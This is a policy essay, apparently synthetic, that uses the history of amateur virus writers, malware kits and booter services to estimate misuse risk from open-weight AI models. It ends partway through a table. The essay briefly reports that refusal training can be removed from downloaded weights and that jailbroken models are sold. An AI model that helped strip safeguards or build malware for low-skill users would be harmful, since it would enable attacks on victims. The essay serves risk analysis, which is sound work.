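# What the history of amateur malware predicts about misuse of open-weight AI models

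## What is being compared: amateur malware and open-weight models

Malware is software written to disrupt, damage or take control of other people's computers. From the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, amateurs wrote much of it, earning nothing from it and sometimes signing their work. A few built menu-driven programs that let people who could not code create their own viruses. Open-weight AI models raise a related worry. Anyone can download one and run it in private, it can write and analyse code among many other things, and its developer cannot take it back. The amateur period is largely over and researchers have documented its rise and decline, so people debating open-weight models have begun to cite it.

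### The vocabulary and the periods

A virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs or documents, and it usually needs a person to run or open them. A worm copies itself from machine to machine over a network. *History of malware* (Milosevic, 2013) makes the same distinction, but malware that spreads by e-mail can fit both definitions. Milosevic classes Melissa, which spread in 1999 as an infected Word attachment, as a virus. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, calls it a worm because it mailed itself onward once somebody had opened it. The GovAI usage is more useful because the network let such programs spread so far.

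The payload is whatever malware does apart from spreading, such as showing a message or deleting files. Many early viruses had almost no payload. An exploit is code, or a technique, that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not allow. A worm with a good enough exploit can spread without anyone clicking on anything.

A malware kit is a program that produces malware from choices the user makes in a menu. Its typical customer was the script kiddie, a person who attacks with tools that others wrote and does not understand how they work. The term, also shortened to "skid", began as an insult among hackers. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the skids of the 1990s as something like apprentices who started with other people's tools and gained skill over time. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues), a study of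 AI coding help for novices, uses the term simply for low-skill, opportunistic attackers. An apprentice may become dangerous later or grow out of it, but someone who remains a novice can do only as much harm as the tool allows.

The first virus for the PC, Brain, appeared in 1986. Two brothers in Pakistan wrote it and put their address and phone numbers in the code. By Milosevic's account, they wanted to prove that the machine was insecure. An infected floppy disk passed the virus to a computer, which passed it to the next disk, so infection spread about as fast as people carried disks around. Enthusiasts swapped viruses and advice on bulletin boards, which were computers that others dialled into over the telephone.

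The first macro virus appeared in 1995. Macros are small programs inside office documents, and a virus written as a macro spreads whenever people share the document. People share documents far more readily than they share programs.

Mail and network worms came next. Halstead and Righetti use a list of seventeen major worms between 1998 and 2023, thirteen of which date from 1999 to 2004. They attribute eight of those thirteen to individuals, but put a question mark beside five of the eight. The list is weak because a worm qualifies if any public source claimed it caused more than $800 million in damage, and Halstead and Righetti do not believe many of those sums. They still accept that major worms declined after 2005, because other evidence shows that worms had become harder to launch.

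Milosevic dates the first malware written only for revenue to 2003, when a mail worm turned infected machines into senders of spam. Hughes and colleagues describe what followed as an industrial transition, in which toolmakers found that they earned more by renting out a working service than by selling a program that the buyer had to configure. In *Throwback Thursday*, published in the trade journal Virus Bulletin, Martin (2015) wrote that organised gangs and states had replaced the script kiddie and the lonely teenager. The four worms on the list that date from after 2004 fit this description, with two from criminal groups and two from states.

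### Open-weight and hosted models

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the outputs are useful. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable hardware and some standard software can run the model.

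An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives Meta's Llama series, the Mistral models and DeepSeek as examples. People often call such models "open source", which overstates their openness because the developer usually keeps the training data and some of the code, so outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch. They can still fine-tune it cheaply by continuing its training on new examples, and this ability is what matters for misuse.

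A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and everything the developer can do about misuse depends on handling each request there. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models, lists the controls available to the developer of a closed model: monitoring use, filtering requests, banning users, improving the safeguards when somebody finds a way round them, and withdrawing the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of this, because copies spread to private machines that nobody monitors.

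Two restraints remain after a model's weights are published, and both are weak. The first is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effect is stored in the weights, and AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo it easily. AISI's testers found that refusals barely slowed them down. The second is the licence. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly forbade, and a developer can do little in such a case.

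AISI acknowledges that open-weight models have benefits. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone else, adapt it to a task, and keep using it without the risk that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is impossible without the weights.

Safeguards on hosted models hinder misuse but don't reliably prevent it. Trust-and-safety practitioners interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) said that people with little technical skill can often prompt mainstream models into breaking their rules, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell access to jailbroken models. But one of the same practitioners also described misusers moving to open models after commercial chatbots tightened their safeguards, which they would have had little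 reason to do if the safeguards hadn't hindered them. Hughes and colleagues, who searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, likewise found encouraging signs that guardrails have an effect. Day-to-day protection therefore differs in degree between hosted and open models, but a developer can never switch off a model once its weights are published.

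### From more able people to more harm

The security writer Bruce Schneier has made the best-known case for reading AI through the history of hacking tools. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) argues that skill and ability were the same thing until computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier grants that this was partly bravado, but says that whatever ability they had came from skills they had learned. Script kiddies had the ability without the skill, and the number of potential attackers grew as their tools spread. Schneier sees AI as continuing this trend much faster.

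Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know where to put explosives, but few of them commit such crimes. Schneier credits their long training, which teaches a code of ethics along with the skill. People who get the ability from a tool do not learn that code. He argues that developers' guardrails will not restrain them for long, because open models will pass from person to person as hacker tools once did. He also argues that no one can remove the dangerous knowledge from the models, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. He recommends using AI for defence and expects a more volatile world.

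The claim that small open models are already "just as good" as the best hosted ones goes too far; AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. The point about ethics fits medicine better than malware, because long training passes on the norms of whoever does the training. Hughes and colleagues describe the hackers of the 1980s as fairly skilled members of a subculture that prized mastery and distrusted authority, and those hackers still broke into corporate and government networks.

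The central inference, from more able people to more harm, needs taking apart, and a simple product will do for that. It is this report's own bookkeeping device, not an established or tested model:

H = P × w × c × s × L

- H is the expected harm over some period, say a year.
- P is the number of people with access to the tool.
- w is the share of them who want to do harm.
- c is the share of those whom the tool makes able to do it.
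- s is the share of attempts that reach a victim.
- L is the mean loss per success, after the victim's defences have done what they can.

Each share applies to the group left over from the line before, and for simplicity every able person makes one attempt.

The numbers in this example are invented. A million people have a tool (P), and one in a thousand of them wants to do harm with it (w), which is 1,000 people. The tool is hard to use, so only 1% of those 1,000 are able to do harm with it (c), which leaves ten people. One attempt in ten succeeds (s), so there is one success, and it costs the victim $200,000 (L). A better version of the tool then raises c fiftyfold, to 50%. The table shows the total loss under different assumptions about the other variables.

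| Case (all numbers invented) | Willing | Able | Successes | Expected harm | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | $200,000 | 1× |
| c rises fiftyfold, nothing else moves | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | $10 million | 50× |
| The 490 newcomers succeed once in a hundred tries | 1,000 | 500 | 5.9 | $1.18 million | 5.9× |
| As above, and defenders halve everyone's chances | 1,000 | 500 | 2.95 | $590,000 | about 3× |
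| Newcomers as good as the old hands, and w triples | 3,000 | 1,500 | 150 | $30 million | 150× |

Harm rises fiftyfold only if the other four factors stay constant, and they probably will not. The ten people who managed the difficult tool had spent months learning it, and people who put in that much work tend to see it through. An easier tool also attracts people who would give it only one evening, and they lower the average success rate even if defenders do nothing. An easier tool can also raise w, because someone who would never have studied for the purpose may still try it out of boredom or spite.

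Defenders affect s and L. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) predicts that AI will give low-skill attackers expertise but also harden the code they attack, possibly by enough that the added expertise falls short. The attempts are also not independent. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's essay observed that a defence that stops one script kiddie stops everyone using the same tool. That was a fair description of people who all ran the same script, but it is a less safe assumption about people who ask an AI model to write them a new one.

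Because c is the share of willing people who are able to commit a crime, it can rise fiftyfold only if no more than 2% of them were able beforehand. A better tool can add little to c where a crime was already easy, and this may be the usual situation for the crimes that low-skill people mostly commit. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skill actors got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. However, their paper dates from March 2026, and AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in models released the following month, so the finding describes an earlier generation of tools.

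The other property is that L is a mean, so a few enormous cases can dominate it. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from the 2017 worm WannaCry at roughly $1 billion and the damage from NotPetya, released the same year, at roughly $10 billion. Averaging the damage from ordinary infections would not have predicted either figure.

For events of that size, Halstead and Righetti use their own model. They sort attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class, they multiply the probability that its members are capable of launching a data-destroying worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing, and then by the damage. They assume there are about a million hobbyist hackers. If each independently had only a 1 in 200,000 chance of being willing, the chance that at least one was willing would still be about 99%. Their own median estimate for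 hobbyists is also 99%, and the median expert in their small survey said 90%. Willingness therefore hardly limits the risk from amateurs, which depends almost entirely on capability. When the harm comes from many small crimes, the number of willing people and their persistence matter a good deal.

Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that, in retrospect, they would have given the number of attackers its own term, as P does here. They also stop their calculation at the first major attack because it would change the conditions for the next, perhaps by frightening defenders into action or inspiring imitators.

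### When history counts as evidence

An argument from analogy holds that because two things are alike in certain known respects, and the first has some further feature, the second probably has it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has produced an acceptable rule for telling the valid arguments of this form from the invalid ones. Such arguments often establish only that an idea deserves investigation. The entry also notes that a misleading analogy can become entrenched because people start to collect the data that fit it.

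*Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) lists several rules of thumb for judging analogies, taken from the philosopher Paul Bartha. An analogy is more plausible if it rests on causal relations, structural similarities count for more than surface ones, and a conclusion is stronger if several analogies support it. Virus kits and AI models are both software that teenagers can download, but that is a surface similarity. A causal claim would be that kits made more people able to make viruses, which led to more attempts and therefore more damage. Each step in that chain corresponds to a factor in the formula and can be checked separately against the historical record.

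By this standard, Halstead and Righetti use the history more precisely than Schneier does. They argue that individuals regularly launched large worms until about 2005, that better security then took away their ability to do so, and that AI that restored this ability would bring the attacks back. This causal argument has an identifiable weak point, which is the assumption that individuals are still as willing to launch such attacks as they were in 2003. Schneier's version is broader and harder to test. The two do not count as several analogies in Bartha's sense, since both draw on the same period of history.

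AI researchers have borrowed ideas from computer security before, and it did not go well. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from the handling of software flaws. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that openness helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that openness works for software flaws because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Other fields lack these advantages. When a researcher published a method in 2003 for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Any lesson from malware that depends on quick, cheap repair will apply only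 to harms that can be repaired the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that published knowledge most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply it but not to have discovered it themselves. Easy-to-use tools extend the benefit to less capable people. Malware kits did this for one narrow trade, and an AI model that explains each step and corrects the user's mistakes could plausibly do it for many.

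A historical comparison can be useful even when the past and present match poorly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Critics object to this comparison because a bomb is a specific weapon and AI is a general technology, but Hatz found that much of the comparison's value did not depend on similarity. We also learn something by finding out that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI, and why. Similarly, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of the tobacco and oil industries but says AI companies need not follow the same path. Three differences between amateur malware and open-weight models are clear from the start. Virus kits offered a fixed menu, while AI models take requests in ordinary language. The amateurs of 2000 attacked machines that hardly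 anyone kept up to date. Defenders at that time had no use for a virus kit, whereas today's defenders can use the same AI models on their own code.

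## Who wrote viruses, why they did it and what made them stop

The factor w, the share of people with a tool who want to use it to do harm, is hard to measure for viruses because many people wanted to write one but not release it, and many who released one didn't want to destroy anything. Most of the first-hand evidence comes from one researcher, Sarah Gordon, who spent the 1990s talking to virus writers while working in antivirus research.

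### Gordon's case studies

Gordon ran a bulletin board that hackers used and went to their conferences, and they talked to her even though she told them she disapproved of viruses. For *The Generic Virus Writer* (Gordon, 1994), she sent a questionnaire to 47 virus writers, and 18 filled it in. Another 43 people from the scene would not complete it but agreed to talk about their histories and motives, and three sent hostile replies. Her doctoral thesis, *Changing the Way the World Thinks about Computer Security* (Ford, 2004), submitted as Sarah Gordon Ford, puts the number of active virus writers in that community at fewer than 100, so she had probably reached a large part of it. She could not check that everyone had written the viruses they claimed, and she heard only from people who were willing to talk to a researcher.

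The questionnaire asked about parents, friends and quarrels, and it included a story that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used to study moral development. A man called Heinz cannot afford the drug that might save his dying wife, so he breaks into the pharmacy and steals it. Kohlberg cared less about whether people approved than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages that people pass through in order as they grow up. At stages 1 and 2, people think about punishment and reward. At stage 3 they think about good motives and other people's approval, and at stage 4 they think about the duty to keep society's rules. At stages 5 and 6, which many adults never reach, they reason from principles they have accepted for themselves, such as the welfare of the many.

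Gordon then described four people in detail, each of whom had written a virus that turned up in the wild:

- The adolescent was 16 and lived with both parents. He had written some twenty viruses, of which he believed three or four had spread. He called destructive code unethical and felt "almost sorry" for the people his viruses infected, but he went on writing them. Gordon put him at stage 2.
- The college student was 18 and had started at about 15, after coming across a virus called Stoned. He had read Kant and Mill, and he admired certain virus writers partly because their main viruses did no damage. She put him at stage 4.
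- The adult had a job and a middle income. He had hoped that programming would get him a good position, and it had not. He called virus writing pointless but distributed viruses, which he pointed out was not illegal. She put him at stage 4 as well.
- The ex-writer, also a student, had stopped because he was busy and bored. He had never thought about the morality of it at the time. She put him at stages 4 and 5.

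Gordon concluded that there was no typical virus writer, that the young ones were morally normal for their age, and that the adults fell below the norm. Her use of Kohlberg's scale is the weakest part of the study. By her own summary, most moral judgements of ten-year-olds fall at stage 2, so it is generous to call that stage normal for a boy of 16. She also says that adult men typically reason at stage 4, which is where she placed the adult. The adult writers stood out because none of them regularly reached stage 5, as adults in her comparison group did. The scale also measures how people reason about a story, which Gordon admits is a poor guide to what they will do.

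Her simpler observations hold up better. Most of the virus writers she studied had friends, studied or worked, and got on tolerably with their parents. The teenager and the students disliked destructive code. Almost all were male. In dozens of conversations, she came across two women with any direct involvement. This description would not have let a teacher or a police officer tell a virus writer from other boys who liked computers.

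### Growing out of it

Gordon reasoned that if the young writers were ordinary, they should stop writing viruses as they grew up, just as teenagers drop other kinds of misbehaviour. Criminologists call this ageing out. *Viruses in the Information Age* (Gordon, 1999) reports that the ex-writer had stayed away from viruses and the college student had given them up. Gordon expected the adolescent to stop too, and she had lost touch with the adult. In her thesis, however, she wrote that all three young men had stopped and the adult was still involved. The follow-up is very small, and because one of the three young men had quit before the study began, at most two quit during it.

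Gordon's wider experience points the same way, though it is only an impression. She wrote that she had repeatedly seen virus writers stop as they got older. Route Fifty's *Profiler analyzes the enemy* (1999) reports that she told a conference that year that most outgrow the behaviour and never produce a very damaging virus. But she also noticed that virus writers were getting older. The members of one well-known group were 23 on average, and the oldest was 33. She thought that mixed messages about whether virus writing was wrong might be keeping people in it for longer.

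New teenagers replace the virus writers who age out, so the scene does not empty. Gordon called this the replacement factor and used it to explain why virus writers kept making the same arguments year after year (it's research, information wants to be free, nobody forces you to download it). Each new group was discovering them for the first time. Suppose 100 people take up virus writing every year and each quits after three years. About 300 are then active at any moment, even though every one of them eventually stops. That number shrinks only if fewer people start or they quit sooner.

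Gordon believed that the virus writers who stayed after their contemporaries left were less morally developed, and that newcomers took them as role models.

### Writing, releasing and destroying

Gordon's counts show that few known viruses were infecting strangers' computers. In October 1993 researchers knew of about 3,200 viruses, of which 71, or roughly 2%, were spreading in the wild. By May 1999 they knew of about 30,000, of which some 150, or 0.5%, were in the wild. These percentages don't measure how many writers tried to spread their viruses, since a badly written virus could fail to spread and one person could write dozens. But some writers kept their viruses at home, and others sent them only to anti-virus companies, to prove that they could write them.

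Many cases fell between keeping a virus private and deliberately releasing it. Writers posted viruses, labelled as such, on bulletin boards and later on websites, and held that downloaders were responsible for whatever happened next. One of Gordon's correspondents, who published his own viruses on a web page, admitted that this was irresponsible and that the claim of "educational purposes" was a lie, including when he made it. He decided that "hobby" was the closest word for what he did. Other viruses escaped by accident. The 16-year-old learned that one of his had ended up on a commercial CD-ROM, probably through a bulletin board in Toronto.

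Most of the writers Gordon met said they rejected destructive viruses, but the CIH virus shows how little that might protect anyone. Chen Ing-hau wrote it in Taiwan in 1998. On 26 April 1999 it overwrote data on the hard disks of infected machines, and on some models it also damaged the chip that starts the computer. *Virus Writers* (Gordon, 2000), a later study of deterrence, cites a Taiwanese report that police traced the virus to Chen, who was by then doing military service. He confessed to writing it, but said his motive was pure research and denied having spread it. He may have been lying, using a ready excuse that the whole scene accepted. If he was telling the truth, a man with no wish to attack anybody wrote one of the most destructive viruses of the decade, and somebody else released it. Either way, he wrote the destructive payload, and victims lost their data whatever he had intended.

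### Bulgaria: status, rivalry and no law

For a few years around 1990, Bulgaria produced more viruses than any other country. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* (1992) cites an American security association's count that 76 of the 318 viruses whose origin was known in 1991 were Bulgarian. The first virus reached Bulgaria in 1988. About three years later Vesselin Bontchev, who headed a virus laboratory at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, wrote *The Bulgarian and Soviet Virus Factories* (Bontchev, 1997). He knew several of the virus writers and described them one by one.

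The first home-grown virus began when Bontchev told a friend that he thought one common type of program file would be much harder to infect than another. The friend promptly wrote a virus that infected the supposedly harder type, then lost interest. A second man, T.P., wrote a virus, then a defence against it, then a virus that beat the defence, and so on through about 50 versions. He took great care not to damage data, but several of his viruses still spread around the world because he shared a computer with colleagues and did not clean up after himself. A third competed to write the shortest virus in the world. Two pupils at a mathematical high school in Varna deliberately released theirs on school and university machines, and seem to have collected infected files afterwards to plot the epidemic's curve. Two programmers said they had written theirs in one night as revenge on a boss who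 had not paid them.

Others wanted recognition. Some sent their viruses directly to anti-virus researchers, and being mentioned in a good anti-virus program was enough of a reward. A student in Sofia then opened a bulletin board for exchanging viruses. Anyone who uploaded a new virus could download the whole collection of about 300. Since the board already had most of the known viruses, writing a new one was easier than finding one, and at least one member wrote a virus partly to get access.

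The most famous of the Bulgarians called himself Dark Avenger. His first virus appeared in the spring of 1989 and infected a program whenever its file was opened, so an anti-virus scanner that did not recognise the virus would spread it to nearly every program on the disk. Every sixteenth time an infected program ran, the virus overwrote a small, random part of the disk. Victims noticed so late that their backups often contained the damage too. When asked why he did it, he answered that "destroying data is a pleasure". He also targeted Bontchev, uploading infected files to foreign bulletin boards under Bontchev's name. Other writers envied his fame and copied pieces of his code, sometimes without understanding it.

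Bulgaria had plenty of skilled programmers who could neither get rich nor make a name from an original product, but they could at least make a name by writing a virus. In an interview for the podcast Malicious Life, Bontchev said that a trained programmer could certainly find work but could not sell software, because everybody pirated it. The Monitor adds that Bulgarian programmers earned at best a hundredth of what Americans did. The lack of jobs that people often cite to explain the Bulgarian scene is therefore only half right.

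Bulgaria had no law against writing or spreading viruses, and Dark Avenger knew it. Police could have traced him by tapping the telephone lines of the bulletin boards he used, but they had no crime to investigate. The Bulgarian scene is therefore a useful test of what happens when nobody is punished. Of Bontchev's eight main cases, four had stopped writing viruses by the time he described them. One had solved his puzzle and moved on to signal processing. T.P. had learned what he wanted to know. The man from Plovdiv who competed over length said that writing viruses was "so easy that it is not interesting", and took up anti-virus programs instead. The fourth still collected viruses but no longer wrote them. Bontchev does not describe any of these four as infecting strangers on purpose. He believed that the Varna pupils were still active, however, and he gives no sign that Dark Avenger had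 stopped. Eight cases prove little, but they agree with Gordon's remark about who stays. Boredom may not stop people who enjoy the damage, even though it stops those who write viruses for the puzzle.

### What the courts did

Outside Bulgaria some authors did face the law. These are the outcomes for the six best known.

| Author | Program and year of release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Morris | Morris worm, 1988 | 1990: three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000 |
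| David Smith | Melissa, 1999 | 2002: 20 months in federal prison |
| Onel de Guzman | ILOVEYOU, 2000 | No trial, because the Philippines had no law that covered it |
| Jan de Wit | Anna Kournikova, 2001 | 2001: 150 hours of community service |
| Jeffrey Parson | A variant of Blaster, 2003 | 2005: 18 months in prison |
| Sven Jaschan | Netsky and Sasser, 2004 | 2005: suspended sentence of 21 months, as a juvenile |

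Only two of the six went to prison. New Jersey prosecutors recommended ten years for Smith under state law, but his plea agreement let him serve the state sentence at the same time as his 20-month federal one, according to the US Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). He was sentenced three years after releasing Melissa.

The Philippines passed a computer crime law within weeks of ILOVEYOU but could not apply it retroactively. Prosecutors in Taiwan needed a victim's complaint before they could charge Chen, and by the end of 1999 they had still not been able to. A technology company hired him after competing with other firms. In the United States, Minnesota law allowed up to ten years in prison for destructive programs, but Gordon found that nobody there had reported an offence.

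For *Virus Writers*, Gordon asked 11 virus writers and 16 anti-virus researchers, after Smith's arrest but before his sentence, whether the arrest had affected the virus-writing community. All the virus writers said no. Eight of the researchers said yes, seven no and one maybe. She also plotted the number of new viruses entering the wild each month and marked four prominent cases, including those of Smith, Chen and Christopher Pile, a British virus writer jailed for 18 months in 1995. The rate did not clearly drop after any of them. The data are noisy, as she says, and the rate might have risen faster without the arrests.

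One of the virus writers who denied that the arrests had affected writing said that distribution had changed a good deal. A server that the scene relied on had gone, the man who hosted it at his workplace had lost his job, and people were afraid to pass code around. Another writer guessed that the arrest had scared a few beginners away. Bontchev, one of the researchers, thought several very active writers had retired, and expected the effect to wear off. At least for a while, the arrests may therefore have discouraged writing less than release, which is what matters for harm.

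A ban on writing viruses could even have backfired. Gordon asked 161 visitors to DEFCON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, about a law against writing self-replicating code. A significant group said such a law would make them more likely to write it, mostly because they saw the law as an attack on free speech. These were only stated intentions, and she had no way to tell how many would have followed through.

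The sentences did little to deter virus writers because they had so little chance of being caught, according to Allan Dyer, one of the researchers Gordon surveyed. He compared them to people who smoked in lifts in Hong Kong. The fine was HK$5,000, but people smoked in lifts all the time because nobody ever caught them. Dyer thought a fine of HK$100 with an even chance of having to pay it would quickly end the practice. Delay also weakened the effect of sentences, according to Gordon's thesis. By the time a court sentenced someone, the people who had known him had often aged out of virus writing, and the newcomers felt no connection with him.

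### Denial-of-service attacks: a better test of policing

There are better numbers for a different kind of amateur offence, the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. "Booter" services sell these attacks to anyone for about $10 to $20 a month, and many of the victims are people playing online games, whose opponents want them disconnected. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how the number of attacks changed when police acted. They counted attacks using decoy machines, which attackers unwittingly enlist and which record who is under attack. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for school holidays, and found five periods, each following a known event, when attacks fell well below what the model predicted.

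| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man involved in the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, alongside other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
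| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers found drops in attacks first and then looked for their causes, so some of the matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make that less likely. The Webstresser takedown reduced attacks in the United States and much of Europe, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation.

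Two of the five events are sentencings, but Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. Other sentencings in the same period had no apparent effect. The vDOS case coincided with a fall of 20% in Britain but no significant change in the United States, and too much else was happening at the time of the Mirai case to attribute any change to the sentencing. According to a press summary from Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, the effect of arrests lasted about two weeks. Closing many services at once had a longer effect, apparently because customers could not find a working booter.

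The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a gentler approach, after British police had already experimented with warnings in person. When a leak exposed the customers of one booter in 2015, police arrested six people and visited about 50 others who had only registered, to tell them that such attacks were illegal and did damage. In December 2016 the authorities arrested 12 customers of another service and issued 30 formal warnings. Nobody can isolate the effect of that second round, because it came during the slump that followed the HackForums closure.

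From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA used Google adverts to tell young people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. During 2017, the growth in attacks had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States on the researchers' scale. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. The vDOS sentencing, also in Britain, came days before the adverts began, so the two effects are hard to separate at first, but the sentencing's effect in other countries lasted weeks and the British plateau lasted more than half a year.

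Booter users told each other that what they did was harmless and more or less legal. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by contradicting this just as newcomers were about to start, rather than by making people calculate their chances of prison. The campaign cut the inflow of new users, but existing users may have carried on as before. Gordon had suspected something similar. In the 1990s she argued that family and peers influence teenagers more than the law does, and in 2000 she suggested that the effort and money going into campaigns to outlaw virus writing might do more good in education.

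### Which motives and restraints carry over to AI models

Most misusers of an AI model are more like the people who bought booter attacks than like Dark Avenger. Booter customers paid for a result and took no pride in how it came about. The old virus writers wanted an interesting challenge and the respect of other programmers, and a model may take away some of both. The man from Plovdiv quit when viruses became too easy to be interesting, and the scene respected people who had done something difficult. Asking a model to write a virus doesn't show that kind of skill. The nearest evidence on how hackers value such work concerns the people who keep booter servers running. The conference slides for Collier, Thomas and colleagues' *Booting the booters* describe their work as tedious and low-status. The wish to impress other programmers drove much of the virus writing in Bulgaria, but it should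 motivate fewer people to misuse AI than it motivated to write viruses.

This is an inference, and it has limits. Dark Avenger's imitators copied code they did not understand and still hoped to share his fame. Someone who wants to impress schoolfriends or get into the news only needs the malware to work. Curiosity also remains a motive, since getting a model to do something is as good a puzzle as infecting a new type of file. Grievance never depended on craft. The two programmers with the unpaid wages needed a night and a good deal of skill to take their revenge. An angry employee with a capable model might do it in the same time without the skill.

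Detection is the restraint that people most expect open-weight models to weaken, because when a model runs on a home computer, its developer has no log of its use. Investigators would have such logs with a hosted model, but they had none in the 1990s, when virus writers worked at home with ordinary programming tools. They caught virus writers through the traces left by releasing a virus. Smith posted Melissa to a newsgroup from a stolen AOL account, and virus writers at the time believed that an identifying number Microsoft's software had put in the document helped to give him away. Running a model in private hides none of these traces, although the model might advise its user on how to leave fewer. On this point, open-weight models largely restore the old conditions, in which the chance of getting caught was low and sentences deterred few people.

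Beginners may also be harder to warn if they use open-weight models. The NCA could reach them with its warning adverts because they all used the same search engine. The developer of a hosted model is even better placed, since it can show a warning when someone makes a request, and the British figures suggest that a plain statement of the law deters some newcomers. Nobody can add such a warning to a model that is already on someone's disk. Police could still place adverts alongside searches for models stripped of their safeguards, and websites that distribute those models could carry warnings, but a user who has downloaded a model need not see them again.

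A strong tool also shortens the time it takes to become capable. Gordon's college student began at 15 and needed time to become competent in assembler, a demanding low-level programming language. During an apprenticeship like that, many people lose interest, find a girlfriend or get a job. In the invented scene, 100 newcomers arrive each year and stay interested for three years, so about 300 people are interested at any time. About 100 of them are capable if learning takes two years, and nearly all are if it takes a week. The same number of people want to write malware, but they no longer age out before they can do it. Even people whose interest or anger lasts only a month, who would previously have quit before learning enough, can now become capable.

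### Whether a few destroyers are enough

Why most virus writers started and stopped may seem irrelevant. One person who wants to destroy things can do so with a strong enough tool, even if the other ninety-nine are curious teenagers who will lose interest within a year. In Halstead and Righetti's calculation for large worms, a million hobbyists almost certainly include someone willing to do the same.

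The history of viruses supports the premise. Dark Avenger was one of perhaps a hundred people in the virus-writing scene, and one of only a handful in Bulgaria. The restraints that worked on the others were unlikely to work on him. He did not share most virus writers' distaste for destructive code, he had no law to fear, and the puzzle was not his only reason for writing. Gordon's finding that most virus writers were normal should therefore not reassure anyone about the rare, enormous attack.

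But the same case shows that will and skill were not enough to cause a catastrophe. Dark Avenger had both, along with complete impunity. His viruses caused epidemics in many countries and ruined a great deal of data, but they did not bring down anything that a society depends on. Most of the computers he could reach were not networked, and his code moved between them on disks or through bulletin boards. The harm was limited by how far an attack could travel (s in the formula) and how much each victim had to lose (L). Both have grown since then, because far more of life runs on connected computers.

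The objection leaves out that the ordinary majority of virus writers also helped destructive people. In the 1990s, someone who wanted to do damage but could not program depended on viruses that the curious had posted for anyone to take. Someone with a capable open-weight model no longer needs them, so persuading hobbyists to keep their creations to themselves, a sensible aim in 1999, would do little to stop him.

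For the many smaller offences, discouraging the majority of potential offenders directly reduces the number of attackers. The British adverts seem to have kept many potential booter customers from starting. Such warnings cost little and don't involve prosecuting teenagers. They are worth repeating for AI misuse wherever beginners still pass through a place where someone can warn them. But they will not reach someone like Dark Avenger, and against such a person defenders have to rely on making the attack itself fail.

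## What ready-made tools gave people without skill

In the formula, c is the share of people willing to do harm who become able to do it when given a tool. Virus kits are the best historical test of how large that share can be, because they were made for people who could not program.

### What kit users chose and what came out

In *Virus Construction Kits*, Fuhs (1994) surveyed the kits of the early 1990s, most of which came from groups of virus writers and circulated on bulletin boards. Some kits had a menu. Others read a short settings file, and Fuhs thought that anyone who could put simple commands together could write such a file in a few minutes with the manual. Either way, the user chose how the virus would spread, what would trigger its payload and what damage the payload would do.

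The earliest kits produced only a finished virus. Later ones produced source code, the text that programmers write and edit, usually with explanatory comments, so a beginner could alter a virus without understanding all of it. The last kit in the table came after Fuhs's survey, and Grazi, who studied it for a security qualification, listed its options. The "VBS" in its name stands for Visual Basic Script, a simple language for automating tasks in Windows.

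| Kit | Date | What the user supplied | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
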